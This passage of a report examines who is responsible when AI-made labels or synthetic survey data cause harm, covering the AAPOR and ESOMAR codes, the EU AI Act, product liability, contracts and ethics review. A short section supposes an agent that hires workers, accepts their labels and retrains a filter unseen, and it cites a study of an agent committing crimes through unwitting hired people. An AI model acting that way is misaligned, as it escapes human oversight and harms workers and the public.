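of the posts. With a sample of 200, the 95% margin of error on the difference in their accuracy is about

1.96 × √(0.18 ÷ 200) = 6 percentage points

so the test could easily miss a real difference of 4 or 5 points. Even if the two models were equally accurate, the backup might label the baker's post correctly and reveal nothing about why the original did not.

The simplest protection is to use a downloadable model from the start and archive its weights with the prompt and settings. A site that prefers a hosted model can keep every input and output, and run its quotation tests before the provider retires the model. It can also have the model relabel the same few hundred posts every week, since a sudden change in the labels would suggest an unannounced update.

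### When the requester is an agent

In the baker's case, people at the site wrote the codebook and bought the labels. They could instead give an agent a budget and tell it to improve the filter. The agent might then write the codebook, hire crowd workers, accept their labels and retrain the filter without anyone at the site reading the rule that caused the error.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines a more extreme case, in which an agent commits a crime by hiring people who don't know they are helping to commit it. The workers lack criminal intent, the agent is not a legal person, and the user may have asked for something lawful. Krook proposes making users and developers liable for some of these harms without proof of intent, and rejects holding the agent itself responsible because it would be impractical.

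A labelling error is easier to deal with because the baker knows which site suspended her. The site is at least as responsible as before, because it set the agent's goal, paid for its work and used the filter. It has even less excuse for not knowing what the codebook said, since it chose not to read it.

Workers are in a weaker position and may not even know that software hired them, as Mehta and Deshkumar found on RentAHuman. An agent may answer a worker's question about quoted insults faster than a busy researcher would, but if it refuses to pay, the worker may have nobody to appeal to. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* found no general protocol for agents to recruit people, pay them and verify their work, so each marketplace has to make its own rules.

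As Krook notes, an agent needs a user's card details or login to hire anyone, so the marketplace can often identify the customer even when the worker can't. It can't do so if the customer uses a false identity or an untraceable payment. A marketplace could solve most of this problem by verifying the person or company behind every account and showing that name to the worker before the task begins.

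## What professional codes, laws and contracts require

The baker has a strong moral case against the site that suspended her, but the site may ignore it unless a rule requires it to act. Most rules written specifically for AI-made data come from professional associations and apply to published research. Some laws might help her, but they cover only certain products and kinds of harm, and contracts mainly protect the companies that sign them.

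### Survey research

In May 2026, a task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) published *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). The guidance ranks the roles AI can play in surveys by their risk to research quality.

| Role of the AI | Example | Risk | Current use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow | Runs several stages of a study | Very high | Low |
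| Data collection | Interviews people or answers in their place | High | Medium |
| Analyst | Cleans, labels or models the answers | High | High |
| Briefer | Summarises the findings | Manageable | Medium |
| Colleague | Helps to write the questions | Manageable | High |

The ranking depends largely on how easily readers can check the AI's work. They can see whether a question is leading, but not how a model labelled 10,000 written answers. The task force notes that researchers were quick to question synthetic respondents but adopted AI labelling with much less scrutiny. The ratings are the task force's own judgement, and they are broad. For example, the high-risk analyst role includes routine data cleaning, which the same report calls low-risk.

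Researchers who use AI to interview, answer or analyse should disclose three things:

- which tasks the AI did, with a short description;
- whether and how people checked its work;
- how many people responded.

The task force advises against reporting the number of AI instances because it depends on technical details and is a weak indicator of quality. However, its example statement for a synthetic study opens with "500 synthetic responses", which a hurried reader could mistake for a sample size. The statement also includes the caveat that such responses cannot have a margin of error.

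#### The new AAPOR code

The task force's disclosure rules were still a proposal when its report came out. AAPOR's Executive Council had unanimously approved a revised code of ethics that included them, and members began voting on it on 6 May, according to AAPOR's *Your Vote Matters* (2026). They adopted it in June.

Under AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), AI-generated cases are not "participants", and researchers who include them in a study of public opinion must identify them. Researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must also report the number of human responses and explain how they generated any synthetic ones.

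These rules might not have prevented the confusion over Aaru's figure on maternal mortality. A note at the bottom of a press release, like the one Aaru's client published, could count as disclosure, and the code does not bind a news site that leaves the note out. But a researcher who follows the code would have to publicly correct an article that misrepresented their data.

The March draft of AAPOR's *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* would also have required researchers to state when they had not used AI, but the adopted version does not. If a report does not mention AI, readers therefore cannot tell whether the researchers did not use it or failed to report it.

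Researchers who use AI to label data must name the software or AI platform and give the settings or decision rules they used. Those who use people must report how many there were, whether they measured agreement between them, and what they found. The code sets no minimum accuracy for either method, so a researcher could comply by reporting that a colleague had looked over a few of the model's labels, although readers could at least see how weak the check was.

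The code also does not explicitly require researchers to report prompts they tried and abandoned. A researcher who tested 90 combinations of model and prompt could describe only the one that gave a significant result. Rothschild and colleagues recommend further disclosures, including prompts, model versions and settings, and urge journals to require them. Their list does not explicitly include abandoned prompts either.

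Another gap concerns suppliers of survey software and respondents, which may use AI to flag suspicious answers without the researcher knowing. The task force asks suppliers to document such uses but places no obligations on them. Researchers can comply with the code by stating that the information is unavailable, so they have little reason to press the supplier for it.

The code is stronger on correcting errors. Researchers must correct any mistake that could affect how people interpret their results, try to reach everyone who received the faulty version, and publish the correction in a similar place to the original. A pollster who found that a model's labels had reversed a comparison between two parties could not just replace a file online. But the code provides no compensation for people harmed by the error. AAPOR can formally investigate a complaint. It expects all survey researchers to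 follow the code, but only its members pledge to do so.

AAPOR used to review its code every five years. According to AAPOR (2026), it will now do so more often because AI is changing quickly. The Insights Association, an American market research body, reviews its own code every year.

### Market research and journals

The international code for market research, which more than 60 associations in over 50 countries recognise, covers both the companies that commission a study and those that carry it out. Under ICC/ESOMAR (2025), researchers have overall responsibility for their work whatever technology they use, and everyone else who contributes has a degree of responsibility that matches their expertise and control. A research company therefore remains responsible for work done by its model, and a client who insisted on synthetic respondents shares that responsibility.

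Researchers must tell their clients when they use AI or synthetic data, and how much human oversight there was. For published findings, researchers and clients must disclose only AI that played "a significant role", a term the code does not define. A company might decide that a model that labelled the answers to one open question out of thirty did not play a significant role, even if the headline finding came from that question.

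Clients can also arrange independent checks of how researchers collected and prepared the data. A client that had bought 20,000 labels could use this right to have its own staff relabel a sample. But the code covers research, so it would probably not apply to a site that buys labels only to train a filter.

Academic journals generally hold authors responsible for AI output. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, does not accept chatbots as authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy. The human authors are responsible for everything in it. If a model's labels lead them to a false conclusion, the usual remedy is a correction or retraction, which fixes the record without compensating anyone.

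### The EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets rules for the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page lists "annotation" and "labelling" among the steps that need suitable procedures. Companies must also consider what they assume the data measure, look for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

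The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's summary omits the qualification about the best extent possible, but only the full text is law. A few wrong labels would therefore not break the rule by themselves. A company that had never compared its model's labels with human ones would probably have a much harder time defending itself.

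These duties are the same for human and machine labels. The company that develops the high-risk system bears them and cannot pass them on to crowd workers or to the provider of the model that labelled the data.

Suppose a model labels 10,000 past job applications as "suitable" or "unsuitable" and marks down people who took time off to raise children. A company trains a hiring tool on these labels. Article 10 would require the company to look for this bias and take steps to prevent it. A public body that enforces equality law could request the tool's documentation through the regulator and might use it to trace the problem to the labels. Article 86 of the Act gives a rejected applicant the right to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. But Article 10 gives the applicant no compensation, and any fines that the EU's AI Office imposes go into the EU budget.

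The duties in Article 10 do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

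Systems already in use on those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private company could therefore start selling the hiring tool in November 2027 and keep its faulty labels for years.

Article 10 would not help the baker even after 2027, because the Act does not list filtering hateful posts as a high-risk use. If she lives in the EU, the Digital Services Act, a separate law, protects her better. It requires sites to give reasons for a suspension, and all but the smallest platforms must let users appeal. She could claim compensation under that law only if the site broke one of its duties. If the site explained the suspension properly and reversed it on appeal, she would probably get nothing for her lost sales.

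### Liability for harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, makes manufacturers liable to compensate people harmed by defective products, even if the manufacturers were not careless. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 rules. Each EU country applies the directive through its own national law.

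Suppose an app that checks photographs of moles was trained on images that a model had mislabelled. It classifies a user's melanoma as harmless, and she needs much more serious treatment as a result. She could claim compensation from the app's manufacturer without proving negligence, but she would have to show that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Wrong labels in the training data might not be enough to show this, because even a good diagnostic tool misses some cancers.

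Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, they can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant has shown that this is likely. The case could then depend on the manufacturer's records of how it checked the labels.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and private data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination by themselves.

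| Person harmed | Article 10 of the AI Act | Product Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Baker who lost $2,000 in sales | Does not apply | No compensation |
| Applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool | Applies from December 2027, without compensation | No compensation |
| Patient whose melanoma an app missed | Probably applies from August 2028, without compensation | Compensation if she proves her case |

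The baker and the applicant may still have claims under national law, for example for breach of contract or discrimination.

The United States has no general federal law on training data comparable to Article 10. People who suffer harm rely mainly on state negligence and product liability law, and courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. Employers must obey discrimination law whatever tool they use. An American baker would have a weak case because Section 230 broadly protects platforms when they remove content or suspend accounts, as well as for what their users post.

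### Contracts

A site that has to compensate its users may want to recover the money from whoever supplied the labels. On Mechanical Turk, it could refuse to pay for bad work, but Amazon took no part in any resulting dispute. Providers of hosted models normally charge for the text they process, whether or not the labels are right. In their standard terms, they commonly warn that output may be inaccurate and limit the damages a customer can claim, often to the fees paid over some recent period. Under both arrangements, the site has to check the labels itself.

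If the photo-sharing site's contract limits the provider's liability to the fees for the job, the site could recover at most about $22, the price of the 20,000 labels. If all 300 suspended users had lost as much as the baker, compensating them would cost $600,000. The baker never agreed to this limit, so it would not normally bind her, but she would still need a legal ground for suing the provider. Under the Product Liability Directive, manufacturers cannot use a contract to limit what they owe an injured person.

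A guarantee of accuracy may help less than the site expects. About 400 of its 20,000 labels were wrong because the codebook had no rule for quoted insults. If there were no other errors, the labels were 98% accurate and would have met a 95% guarantee. The site could have demanded a minimum accuracy on quoted insults, but only if it had thought of them in advance, and then it could have added a rule to the codebook instead.

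A more useful clause would require the supplier to keep records and relabel any type of post that the site later finds was consistently mislabelled. A specialist labelling company might agree to this. A site that signs up for a hosted model online usually has to accept the standard terms, but relabelling with a model is cheap enough that the site can pay for it.

Contracts can also make professional rules easier to enforce. ICC and ESOMAR encourage researchers and clients to require compliance with the ICC/ESOMAR code in their contracts. If a research company then secretly used synthetic respondents, the client could sue for breach of contract as well as complain to a professional association.

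### Ethics review when nobody answers

Universities usually require an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, to review research on people before it begins. Rothschild and colleagues explain that, under US federal rules, a person is a human subject if a researcher collects data by interacting or intervening with them, or acquires private information that can identify them. A study with synthetic respondents may do neither.

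Suppose a researcher wants to know how many undocumented migrants avoid hospitals because they fear deportation. Interviewing 200 migrants would need careful review, since a leak of their names could put them in danger. If the researcher instead asked a model to answer as 200 imaginary migrants, the study would probably need no review, because nobody would be interviewed and there would be no private information to leak.

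Surveying AI agents instead of migrants spares real migrants the risks of taking part, but the results still describe them. If a researcher wrongly reports that few migrants avoid hospitals, a city might close a clinic that many of them need. No migrant would have had the chance to refuse, object to the wording or give a different answer. The danger is greater because models often do worst on the small groups that are hardest to interview.

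Ethics review would not fully solve this problem even if it applied. Under US rules, review committees should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as its influence on public policy, as risks of the research. Review mainly protects human participants, which a synthetic study does not have.

#### Digital twins and consent

Digital twins raise a different problem because each one represents a real person. Under AAPOR's code, participants can refuse to answer any question. Suppose a woman agrees to a long interview but declines to say whether she has had an abortion. A researcher could later ask her digital twin the same question. The researcher would then have sensitive information, true or false, about someone who had chosen not to give it.

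Rothschild and colleagues warn that AI can infer such details and identify people in supposedly anonymous data. They conclude that people may still count as human subjects when researchers reuse old data. This depends largely on whether the researcher can identify them, which may be possible even with names removed.

The 2,058 people in Twin-2K-500 are an example. Twenty yes-or-no answers can form 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the answers were evenly split and unrelated, the chance that any of the other 2,057 people matched a given person on all twenty would be about 0.2%. Somebody who knew that a colleague had taken part and knew twenty such facts about her could almost certainly find her record. Real answers are related, so it might take more than twenty, but the dataset has hundreds for each person.

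This risk left AAPOR's council "torn" over whether members could still promise to protect respondents after sharing anonymised data, according to its leaders' notes on the March draft of the revised code. AAPOR's *Call for Comments* (2026) asked members to suggest better wording. Under the adopted code, researchers are to consider what readily available AI tools can do and take reasonable steps to avoid violating participants' privacy.

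Labelling can also affect survey respondents' privacy, because if a researcher sends their written answers to a hosted model, the provider may keep them or use them for training. Rothschild and colleagues advise researchers to tell participants about this before they consent. When an outside company will keep the data, they recommend a clearly labelled section of the consent form or a separate question, with a chance to opt out where feasible.

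AAPOR's code does not specifically require permission to build a digital twin, although participants have a right to honest information about how researchers will use their identifiable data. A researcher could ask for permission in the original consent form and let participants list topics the twin should not answer questions about.
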